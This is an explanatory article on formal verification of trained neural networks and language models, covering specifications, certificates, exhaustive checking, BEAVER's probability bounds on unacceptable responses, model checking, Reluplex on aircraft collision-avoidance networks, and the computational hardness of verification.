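# Proof and Verification Evidence for the Safety of Trained AI Models

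## Claims about a trained model and what it takes to prove them

Formal verification of machine learning uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained model behaves. Newcomb and Ochoa's February 2026 literature review, *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, defines it as any rigorous mathematical method of reasoning logically about a system's behaviour that gives guarantees "against specified formal properties". The usual alternative is testing, in which engineers run the model on a set of inputs and examine the outputs. Testing works on models of any size, but each test covers only the input used. A proof can cover untested inputs, sometimes infinitely many, but the claim it establishes is narrower and more exact.

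### A trained network as a fixed function

A neural network takes a list of numbers and returns another list of numbers. It is made of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Training sets the weights and biases by repeatedly adjusting them to fit examples. Once training stops, the weights and biases are fixed, and the network is an ordinary mathematical function that one could in principle write out on paper, which is why it is possible to prove things about it.

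Someone can know every weight in a network without knowing what function it computes. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) compare two tiny networks of the same shape, each with two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. The first has weights of 1, −1 and 0, and a line of algebra proves that it returns exactly the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, and Bollig remarks that it is less clear what this network computes. For the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93) it returns 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79, each close to the larger input. Three results are not enough to establish whether the pattern holds for other inputs, and large networks have millions or billions of weights like these.

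A language model is a fixed function too. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with fixed parameters as a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability for every possible next token. To produce a response, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and calls the model again, until it draws a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. The same prompt can therefore lead to different responses, even though the function is fixed. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 make a response with probability 0.36.

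### A small network and two claims

The following network is small enough for hand calculation, which makes it useful for comparing methods of proof:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), with x1 and x2 both between 0 and 1.

For the input (0.7, 0.2), one unit receives 0.5 and returns it, the other receives −0.5 and returns 0, and so f = 0.5. For (0.3, 0.6) the result is 0.3. Consider two claims about this network:

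- Claim A: f(x1, x2) is at most 1.5 for every pair of inputs between 0 and 1.
- Claim B: f(x1, x2) is at most 0.9 for every such pair.

Claim A is true and claim B is false. The two values just calculated agree with both claims, so they don't show which one is true, and infinitely many pairs are left to try.

Each claim applies a specification to the network, stating precisely which inputs are considered and which outputs are acceptable. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) writes specifications as a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. One of his examples, from earlier work by Katz and colleagues, is a network that advises an aircraft how to steer when another aircraft is near. The network scores each possible action, and the aircraft takes the one with the lowest score. The precondition is that the other aircraft is slow and at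 least 55,947 feet away, and that the aircraft itself is flying fast. The postcondition is that the score for doing nothing stays below 1,500.

Researchers have studied local robustness more than any other property. A model is locally robust at a given input if its answer stays the same for every input within a stated distance of it. For an image classifier, the specification might require the answer "dog" for every picture whose pixels each differ by at most 0.1 from those of a particular photograph of a dog.

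### Universal, existential and statistical claims

A universal claim is about every case in a set. Claims A and B are universal, and so is local robustness. The general form is "for all x in X, ψ(f(x))", where X is the set of admissible inputs and ψ is the condition on the output. A proof has to cover all of X, but a single bad case, called a counterexample, is enough to refute the claim. For example, the input (−5, −3) refutes the conjecture, suggested by the three values above, that the output of Bollig's untidy network always lies near the larger input. All three units receive negative numbers and return 0, so the output is the final bias, 0.07, rather than a number near −3. *Provably safe systems* (2023), which argues for mathematical proof as the route to controlling advanced AI, says that safety evaluations can likewise "prove the presence of problems, but not the absence of problems".

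An existential claim says that at least one case of some kind exists, such as a prompt that makes a chatbot print a stored password or a pair of inputs that takes f above 0.9. Unlike a universal claim, it can be proved with a single witness, meaning a concrete object that anyone can check directly. Refuting it means showing that no case in the whole set qualifies, which is itself a universal claim. Verification programs use this relationship, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains. They negate the property and search for an input that satisfies the negation. If such an input exists, the problem is "satisfiable" (SAT) and the input is a counterexample. If the program can show that there is none, the problem is "unsatisfiable" (UNSAT) and the original property holds.

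The organisers of the yearly competition for these programs rely on the same asymmetry. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody generally knows the right answers in advance. When two programs disagree, the one that reports a violation must therefore supply a valid counterexample for the organisers to accept its verdict.

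A statistical claim is about how often something happens. For the small network, one might be that a pair of inputs drawn uniformly at random gives f above 0.9 with probability at most 0.05. A statistical claim must specify a distribution (here, uniform), which sets how likely each case is, because the same claim about the same network may be false under a different distribution. One bad case does not refute a statistical claim unless the claim allows no bad cases. Proving or refuting the claim requires a bound that puts the probability clearly on one side of the stated threshold.

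Such a bound can come from calculation or from sampling. *PREMAP* (2024) works backwards from outputs to find a region of inputs that are certain to produce acceptable outputs. If that region fills at least 90% of the volume of the input set, this proves that at least 90% of the inputs, by volume, are acceptable. Sampling can't give the same certainty, because a sample may be unrepresentative. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) estimates how many inputs satisfy a property, to within a stated error and with a stated probability of being right. Such results contain two probabilities that are easy to confuse. In "with 99% confidence, at most one response in 1,000 is harmful", one in 1,000 is the limit on the model's rate of harmful responses, while 99% is how often the measurement procedure gives a correct limit.

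A probability claim about a language model also depends on what is treated as random, since users send varying prompts and the program draws tokens at random. Nazeri and colleagues hold the prompt fixed and bound the probability of a harmful response over the token draws alone, whereas some earlier work samples the prompts. Statistical claims are hard to avoid for language models because the softmax, the usual formula for next-token probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero. Unless the program discards unlikely tokens, every response within the length limit is possible. The claim "the model never writes this sentence" is then false, and the useful question is how improbable the sentence is. A claim can also combine forms, as in "for every prompt on this list, the probability of a harmful response is below 0.001".

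### Verifiers, certificates and non-constructive proofs

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a specification for a given network, and it may return "unknown" if it can do neither. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false specification as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves or refutes every specification it accepts. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A sound but incomplete verifier may fail to prove the true claim A, but it will never report the false claim B as proved. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) describes the same trade-off. The competition's scoring gives some idea of how specialists weigh the two kinds of failure. Ladner and colleagues list 10 points for a correct verdict, none for "unknown" or a timeout, and a penalty of 150 for a wrong verdict.

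Anyone can check a refutation by running the network on the counterexample. A verifier's report that a claim is proved, meaning that no counterexample exists, needs separate evidence, because a verifier with a bug could print the same report. That evidence can be a certificate, a recorded object, such as a proof log or a function, that others can use to recheck the claim without trusting whoever produced it. The idea predates neural network verification. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes algorithms that return, with each answer, a witness that the answer is correct. A separate checker then examines the witness, and it can be much simpler than the program that produced the answer. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 takes some effort, but multiplying 83 by 97 confirms that the number is not prime. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks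 via Rational Certificates* (2025) applies this idea to neural networks, so users need to trust only a small checker, not the solver.

Mathematicians can also prove an existential claim without producing a witness, using a non-constructive proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* gives a well-known proof of this kind, which shows that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. If √2 to the power √2 is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives 2, which is rational. One of the two cases must hold, so an example exists, but the argument doesn't establish which case holds.

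A proof can show that a model behaves a certain way on some input without identifying that input. For example, a classifier with ten labels must give the same label to at least two of any eleven images, whatever its weights, but this does not identify the two images. With eleven images, one can find them by running the classifier. When the set is too large to search, the proof may be the only evidence available, and a developer cannot block a particular harmful prompt knowing only that one exists.

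### Why "the model is safe" is not yet a provable statement

A proof needs a defined set of cases and a condition on the output, and the sentence "the model is safe" specifies neither. Engineers can prove some conventional programs fully correct because the right answer can be defined mathematically. Albarghouthi calls this unrealistic for deep learning, arguing that people train networks to translate or to recognise cats because nobody can define those tasks mathematically. Bollig adds that anyone who could write down exactly when a picture shows a dog would probably not need the network. Verification can address narrower properties that somebody has chosen and written down. Albarghouthi and others think that choosing these properties is harder than proving them.

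A theorem about a network holds for particular weights, so those have to be fixed first. Further training, or rounding the weights to save memory, produces a different function to which the old proof does not automatically apply. For a language model, the sampling settings have to be fixed too. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model's responses to one prompt at two values of the temperature, which controls how often unlikely tokens are chosen. They saw no harmful responses at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

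The claim must next specify the inputs, which may be a range of numbers, a neighbourhood of one image, a list of prompts, or a distribution over any of these. It also needs a test of which outputs are acceptable. For the small network, the test is a comparison with 1.5 or 0.9. A test for text is much harder to define because nobody can list every harmful response, so researchers use an oracle, a fixed procedure that labels a response as acceptable or not. The oracle may be a list of banned words or a trained classifier, and Nazeri and colleagues also allow for human moderators. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a verifier for language models, acknowledges that harmfulness has "no complete formal specification" and that its guarantees are relative to the chosen oracle. If the oracle passes a harmful response, the theorem counts that response as acceptable.

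A claim must also specify the arithmetic, which is easy to forget. Computers round the real numbers used in textbook networks, so an output very close to the limit can land on either side of it depending on the software. The organisers of the 2026 competition settled such cases by naming one version of the software that runs the networks. Claim A is exact in all these respects. Its weights are 1 and −1, its inputs fill a square, its test is a comparison with 1.5, and its arithmetic is that of the real numbers. For a claim about consequences outside the computer, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) also requires a world model, a mathematical description of the surroundings in which the system acts.

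Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, advise policymakers to ask of any proposed safeguard, "What, precisely, is being assured?", and to separate proved guarantees from measured reliability and untested expectation. Once a claim is precise, several kinds of evidence can support or refute it. A computer can test every case if there are few, and a verifier can calculate limits on the network's output over a whole region if there are infinitely many. A counterexample disproves a universal claim, and certain specially constructed functions can prove one. Researchers who have worked out how a network arrives at its answers can sometimes use the explanation to shorten a proof. Random samples support statistical claims up to a stated confidence. General theorems establish that some object exists, or that no method of a given kind can succeed, often without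 reference to any particular weights. A model can also attach a proof to each answer, which can be checked without proving anything about the model itself.

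## Checking every case

The most direct way to prove a claim about every input a specification allows is to run the model on each one and check the output. This method, called enumeration, amounts to a proof if the set of inputs is finite, the test is deterministic (repeating a case gives the same result), and the run covers every case with the same weights, software and arithmetic that people will use. The proof doesn't depend on the network's internal structure, so the method works for networks that nobody understands.

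Suppose the small network's inputs come from 8-bit sensors, so x1 and x2 can each take only the 256 values 0, 1/255, 2/255 and so on up to 1. A laptop can run the network on all 256 × 256 = 65,536 pairs in well under a second. The largest output is 1, for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), which proves claim A (at most 1.5) for all 65,536 pairs. Claim B (at most 0.9) fails for 702 of the pairs, about 1.1%, and we can list every one of them from the results.

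These results settle the claims only for 8-bit inputs. A third claim, that f is always either 0 or at least 0.0039, is true for all 65,536 pairs because two different 8-bit values are at least 1/255 apart, but it is false for (0.5, 0.501), where f = 0.001. Extending claim A to all real inputs requires a fact that can be proved by algebra but not by the 65,536 runs: f never changes by more than the total change in its two inputs. Every real pair is within 1/510 of an 8-bit pair in each coordinate, so f cannot exceed 1 + 2/510, or about 1.004.

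Another solution is to change the system so that the gaps no longer matter. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, put a rounding step q in front of a network f, so that the deployed system computes f(q(x)). This step rounds every real input to a point on a finite grid before it reaches the network, so checking every grid point covers every real input. They tested this on networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, like the one in Albarghouthi's example. Engineers train such networks to compress a huge table of recommended actions, so the table supplies a natural grid, which has five inputs and 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 points.

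Running the larger of their two networks on the whole grid took 0.87 seconds, enough to check any number of properties at once. ReluVal, a verifier that reasons about regions of real inputs, needed 171 seconds for a single property of the same network. The comparison slightly favors enumeration because ReluVal analysed the network without the rounding step, which is a harder problem. Rounding also makes the system coarser, since the 41 grid values for an angle are 9 degrees apart and the advice can change abruptly halfway between them. Jia and Rinard consider this acceptable because earlier simulations had shown that using the nearest table entry avoids collisions effectively.

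### How quickly the cases multiply

Most models have more possible inputs than this. Pictures of handwritten digits are commonly 8-bit greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels. Each of the 784 pixels can take 256 values, so there are 256^784, or about 10^1888, possible images. Checking local robustness involves far fewer images, but still too many. If each pixel may stay the same or move one step up or down, a single image has 3^784, or about 10^374, variants. Text also has too many possible inputs. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10^50 sequences, and a computer checking a billion per second would need more than 10^23 times the age of the universe. Researchers have proved properties of toy transformers by brute force, but only with very small vocabularies and very short inputs.

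A faster method than checking every case may exist for a particular network, but a finite number of cases alone does not guarantee one. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that verifying networks that calculate with small integers is PSPACE-hard for specifications written in terms of individual bits. The problem is therefore at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Nobody knows a fast general method for problems of this kind.

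### Exploring a language model's responses to one prompt

For a language model with a fixed prompt, the cases are the possible responses. There are far too many to list, but some are far more likely than others, and a small number may account for most of the total probability. BEAVER, a verifier by Wadhwa and colleagues, uses this unevenness to calculate bounds on the probability that the response is acceptable.

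BEAVER arranges the responses as a tree. The root is the empty response, and each branch adds one token. A single run of the model, called a forward pass, gives the probability of every possible next token, so it "expands" a partial response into all its one-token continuations. Let μ(s) be the probability of reaching a sequence s, again the product of its token probabilities. When a response is complete, the oracle accepts or rejects it. At any moment, the ends of the branches fall into three sets: accepted responses A, rejected responses R, and unresolved sequences U, which are unfinished or still waiting for the oracle. The bounds are

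- lower bound = Σ μ(s) over all s in A
- upper bound = Σ μ(s) over all s in A and U = 1 − Σ μ(s) over all s in R.

The program computes the lower bound by treating everything unresolved as unacceptable, and the upper bound by treating it all as acceptable. P lies between the two at every step, so a user can stop the program at any time and still have valid bounds.

Suppose a prompt asks a model for a stored password, "swordfish", and the oracle rejects any response that contains it. The first forward pass gives three branches: "No" with probability 0.6, "swordfish" with 0.3 and "Maybe" with 0.1. BEAVER always takes the most probable unresolved sequence next.

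| Forward pass | Result | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Expand the root | Three unresolved branches | 0 | 1 |
| 2. Expand "No" | The response ends here with probability 0.9, so "No" as a whole response has probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54; the oracle accepts it | 0.54 | 1 |
| 3. Expand "swordfish" | The response ends here with probability 0.8, so it has probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24; the oracle rejects it | 0.54 | 0.76 |

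After three passes, sequences with a total probability of 0.22 are still unresolved, but the model certainly gives an unacceptable response at least 24% of the time. BEAVER could reject the whole "swordfish" branch as soon as it appears, because no continuation can remove the password from a response. That would make the third pass unnecessary and lower the upper bound to 0.7.

The user chooses a tolerance ε, and BEAVER stops when no unresolved sequence has a probability above ε. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that, among verifiers that build the tree one expansion at a time, none can reach the tolerance in fewer forward passes than one that always expands the most probable sequence first. The proof relies on adding a token never making a sequence more probable, so if a partial response has a probability above ε, every shorter one leading to it does too. Every verifier has to expand all partial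 responses above ε, since skipping one would leave a sequence above ε unresolved, and the most-probable-first rule expands only those. The probabilities of all sequences of one length add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1/ε of them can exceed ε. With ε = 0.001 and responses of up to 32 tokens, this makes fewer than 32,000 expansions, compared with about 10^160 possible sequences.

The theorem concerns the size of each unresolved sequence, but many small ones can add up to a large total. In one test with ε = 0.001, the average gap between the two bounds was about 0.25.

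### What BEAVER found

Wadhwa and colleagues ran BEAVER on five models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts for each of three tasks. In the privacy task, the oracle rejects any response containing one of 3,294 e-mail addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of a company's e-mails. In the code task, the model continues a program from just before a line that a benchmark labels insecure, and the oracle checks for known insecure patterns. In the toxicity task, the model continues a sentence, and a trained classifier classifies the continuation as toxic or not. Every prompt also included instructions meant to make the model misbehave, so the results don't describe ordinary use.

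A prompt counts as risky if the upper bound on P is below 0.9, safe if the lower bound is at least 0.9, and open otherwise. This is a weak standard for safety, because the model may still respond unacceptably to a safe prompt up to one time in ten.

| Model | Privacy: risky / safe / open | Code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
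| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Model size mattered less to BEAVER's results than the length and variety of the responses. E-mail addresses are short and there are few likely ones, so BEAVER settled most privacy prompts with 15 to 26 forward passes. A program can continue in many ways, and BEAVER left 40% to 54% of the code prompts unsettled. For Qwen3-4B, reducing the tolerance ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 cut the number of unsettled code prompts from 176 to 99 but raised the average number of forward passes from about 220 to more than 6,100.

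At the standard settings, a code or toxicity prompt took about two minutes. The program worked on 32 prompts at a time, so a full set of 300 took less than 25 minutes on one graphics processor (two for the 70-billion-parameter model). The researchers also built a comparison verifier that draws random responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. Its bounds are also sound, but drawing the same response again doesn't tighten them. On toxicity, summed over the models, BEAVER proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as this verifier did, with less than a quarter of the forward passes. The method of Nazeri and colleagues bounds the probability of harmful responses from one side only, so it can prove a prompt risky but never safe.

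### What a BEAVER result covers

Each verdict applies to one exact prompt, and a reworded prompt needs its own check. Wadhwa and colleagues combine verdicts on sampled prompts into statistical claims about a larger collection. Responses are limited to 16 tokens for privacy and 32 for the other tasks. A response that reaches the limit counts as complete, so the check would miss any harmful text that came after it. Longer responses take more computation to check, which is a serious restriction because models routinely write thousands of tokens. For reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, the researchers sampled a chain, held it fixed and explored only the answers that could follow.

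The main results are for temperature 1, where the program draws tokens with exactly the model's probabilities. Many deployed systems favour likely tokens more strongly, and BEAVER can verify those settings directly. With one such combination, the number of open code prompts for Qwen3-4B fell from 144 to 9, with nearly all of them becoming safe, while the number of risky prompts barely changed. A developer would therefore do better to verify the settings that users will get.

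The oracle can produce both false positives and false negatives. The privacy oracle does not detect any address outside its list, and the toxicity classifier depends on a cut-off score that somebody has to choose. In an earlier experiment with 318 prompts, raising the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201, and each count is correct for the definition of toxicity that its cut-off sets.

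The condition that the test be deterministic can also fail. BEAVER draws no random samples, yet two runs with identical settings gave different results on 3 to 6 of 300 prompts because rounding had slightly shifted the model's calculated probabilities. Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *LLM-42* (2026), a system for making language models reproducible, addresses the usual cause of this problem in language models. Servers process requests from several users together in batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the processor adds numbers. The same prompt can then produce slightly different probabilities and eventually different tokens.

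Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a graphics processor repeating one matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical bits every time. Engineers can write routines whose results do not depend on the batch, and *DiFR* (2025) notes that these give exact repeatability as long as the model, the software and the device stay the same. But real services often mix several types of processor. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results across three generations of processor, though so far only for a model's linear layers. Without such measures, checking every case on one machine proves only how the model behaves on that machine.

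### Bounded model checking of responses

Model checking, an older technique for verifying hardware and software, represents a system as a finite set of states with transitions between them and uses a program to examine every path through them. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies it to generated text. Each state is a piece of text, and each transition adds a token with the probability the model assigns to it. PCTL is a logic for statements about systems with probabilistic transitions, such as "the probability of eventually reaching a state with property X is below 0.1".

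Their tool limits the number of states by following only the most probable tokens at each step, stopping when their combined probability reaches a threshold α or when it has k tokens. All other tokens lead to a single dead-end state. With α = 0.9, k = 5 and the opening words of Nabokov's *Lolita* as the prompt, the tool built about 1,800 states for the next five tokens. The probability of generating text very similar to the original was 0.33 for Gemma-7B and 0.06 for the smaller Gemma-2B. Less predictable text required much more computation. For the five tokens after "The player won because", the tool built about 255,000 states for Mistral-7B and took about 13 hours.

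The results are exact for the shortened process, but the full model may behave differently. With α = 0.8, five steps may retain as little as 0.8^5, or about a third, of the total probability, and less if the limit of k tokens applies first. A calculated chance of 0.04 that a phrase appears is therefore only a lower bound, and a calculated chance of 0 does not prove that the phrase is impossible. BEAVER also ignores very unlikely tokens, but it adds their probability to the upper bound, so its interval still contains the true value.

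### Every prompt up to a given length

A stronger claim would cover every prompt in a set, for instance "no prompt of up to ten tokens makes the model print the password". *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the work required to verify such a claim. A black-box verifier, which can only submit inputs and observe outputs, needs in the worst case a number of queries proportional to the number of prompts in the set. For ten tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, that is on the order of 10^50 queries.

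The bound is stated without proof, but a short argument shows why it holds. Suppose a verifier reports the claim as proved after trying every string except one. A second model could give the same answers on all those strings and print the password on the remaining one. The verifier would report the same verdict for both models, and it would be false for the second. A sound black-box verifier therefore cannot report a proof until it has tried every string. The argument does not apply to verifiers that read the weights, or to methods that make only a statistical claim.

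Agarwal and colleagues conclude that practical verification needs a structured domain, one with a compact description that a program can reason about without listing its members. Software agents built on language models offer an example, because they often follow a fixed workflow in which each step allows only certain next steps. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes AgentProof, a tool that translates a safety policy into a small automaton, a machine with a few states that change as events occur. For the policy "never send an e-mail before the user approves it", three states are enough: not approved, approved and violated. The tool combines this automaton with the workflow and checks whether any reachable combination breaks the policy. A workflow with 20 steps gives only 60 combinations, which cover runs of any length, including endless loops. The result holds whichever permitted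 step the model chooses, but it does not cover what the model writes within a step.

Other researchers query the model, but only in situations that can arise. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) have language models play simple games using a fixed prompt template with a few numbers filled in. In Frozen Lake, a player crosses a 4 × 4 grid of slippery ice, trying to reach a goal without falling into one of four holes. Only the player's position changes in the prompt, so there are at most 16 possible prompts. The researchers fix the random seed so that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, then record its move for each reachable square. They pass the resulting system to a model checker, which calculates the exact probability that the player falls into a hole.

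For four of the five small models tested, that probability was between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a conventional program trained on the game. The fifth, a version of Mistral, had a probability of 0, but it stayed out of the water by never completing the task. It could reach only four states, and any route to the goal crosses at least seven squares. The specification did not require the model to reach the goal. The results also depend on the prompt template, the program that reads the model's answer, and the mathematical description of the ice.

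Agarwal and colleagues want to go further by converting the language model itself into a weighted automaton, whose transitions carry numbers such as probabilities, so that existing automata methods would apply. Their procedure needs a table with a row and a column for every string up to some length. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a maximum length of only two, the table would have about 10^20 entries. They have not yet been able to try the method on a real transformer.

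## Proving a property for a whole region of inputs

A verifier can cover infinitely many inputs by using the network's weights to calculate with a whole region instead of single points. ReLU networks suit this approach because they are piecewise linear. Each unit either passes its input on or returns 0, and as long as no unit switches between the two, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Exact verifiers work through every combination of unit states that can occur in the region. Approximate verifiers calculate bounds on the output that hold for all combinations at once, which is much faster, but the bounds may be too loose to show whether the property holds. The strongest current verifiers start with bounds and examine separate cases only where the bounds are inconclusive.

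### Exact encodings

If a ReLU has input z and output y, then either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z. These conditions are linear, and Bollig uses them to translate any ReLU network into linear real arithmetic, a logic of sums, fixed multiples and comparisons of real numbers. An algorithm can decide whether any given statement in this logic is true.

In the small network f, let z = x1 − x2, so one ReLU receives z and the other receives −z. To test claim A (f is at most 1.5), a verifier adds the negated claim, f > 1.5, and looks for a solution in each of the four possible cases.

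| Input of first ReLU (z) | Input of second ReLU (−z) | Output f | Can f exceed 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | none | No, this case cannot occur |
| positive | zero or negative | x1 − x2 | No, f is at most 1 |
| zero or negative | positive | x2 − x1 | No, f is at most 1 |
| zero or negative | zero or negative | 0 | No |

No case has a solution, so claim A holds for every pair of real inputs between 0 and 1, including those between the 8-bit values. For claim B, the negated property is f > 0.9. The second row of the table then has a solution, x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, which is a counterexample to the claim.

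Within a single case all the conditions are linear, and linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, solves such problems quickly even when they have thousands of variables. The difficulty is the number of cases, because n ReLUs have up to 2^n combinations. Verifiers therefore pass the conditions to a solver that tries to rule out many combinations together. An SMT solver ("satisfiability modulo theories") combines a search through logical alternatives with a procedure for arithmetic. A mixed-integer solver handles linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU whose input lies between −1 and 1, it needs one extra variable a, which is 0 or 1, and four conditions:

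y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ a, y ≤ z + 1 − a.

If a = 1, the conditions force y = z, and if a = 0, they force y = 0.

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

In 2017, dedicated programs could handle only networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented an SMT solver that extends the simplex method, a classic procedure for linear programming. The solver treats each ReLU as a basic operation instead of splitting it into two cases at the start.

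Reluplex keeps a tentative value for every quantity in the network, with separate values for the input and output of each ReLU. At first these values may be inconsistent with one another. The program repeatedly picks a violated condition and repairs it, which may violate another. If it has repaired the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into the two cases for that ReLU. It also narrows the range of each quantity, and it doesn't need to split on a ReLU once it finds that the input can only be positive or only negative. In the experiments, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others.

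The test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its 45 networks together take up less than 3 megabytes and were meant to replace a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and takes in five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests could not rule out faulty advice in encounters that fell between the simulated ones.

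Katz and colleagues first compared solvers on eight simple problems about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per problem. Two general SMT solvers solved none, two others solved two each, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking 2 to 93 seconds on each. Katz and colleagues then used Reluplex to check ten properties that matter for safe flight. Albarghouthi uses the first of these as an example.

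| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the other aircraft is distant and slow, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proof for 41, timeout for 4 |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proof for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| 3 and 4. If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Proof for all |
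| 5. If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proof |
| 7. If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout |
| 8. If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |
| 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent in three other regions | 1 each | Proof |

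The 41 proofs of the first property took about 110 hours. The developers judged the 35 violations of property 2 acceptable because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice, which made the specification stricter than the system needed. The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a fault that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, so Katz and colleagues did not claim that its proofs were strictly sound. The networks remain a standard benchmark, and the 2026 competition still ran verifiers on them.

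### Why verification is hard in the worst case

Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for a large family of other problems, including many in scheduling and routing for which nobody has found a fast method. It is NP-complete if it also belongs to that family. The proof shows how to translate one of these problems into a question about a ReLU network.

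The puzzle, called 3-SAT, gives a list of clauses about variables that are true or false, and asks whether some choice of values satisfies every clause. One of Bollig's examples has three clauses:

(X1 or X2 or X3) and (not X1 or X2 or not X3) and (not X2 or X3 or X4).

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and replace "not X" by 1 − X. If a clause has terms r1, r2 and r3, a single ReLU calculates whether it holds:

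1 − ReLU(1 − r1 − r2 − r3).

If all three terms are 0, the ReLU returns 1 and the result is 0. If at least one term is 1, the ReLU returns 0 and the result is 1. The network adds the three results, so its output is 3 exactly when all the clauses hold. Setting every variable to 0 gives an output of 2, because the first clause fails. Setting X2 and X3 to 1 gives 3, so the puzzle has a solution.

The network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. If every variable is 0.5, the terms of each clause add up to 1.5, and the network would return the full score for any puzzle, even one with no solution. Bollig therefore gives the network an extra output for each variable r, equal to ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5. This output is 0 only if r is 0 or 1, and the specification requires it to be 0. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the main output can reach 3 would then solve any 3-SAT puzzle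 quickly.

A problem is in NP if every yes answer has a proof that can be checked quickly. The original argument for placing the search for a counterexample in NP was that one can guess an input and run the network on it. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper, points out that this input might have too many digits to write down. Guessing which case applies to each ReLU avoids the problem, because a linear program can then find the input. Proving that a property holds for the whole region means showing that no counterexample exists, which Bollig classifies as coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete. No known method gives every true claim of this kind a short, easily checked proof.

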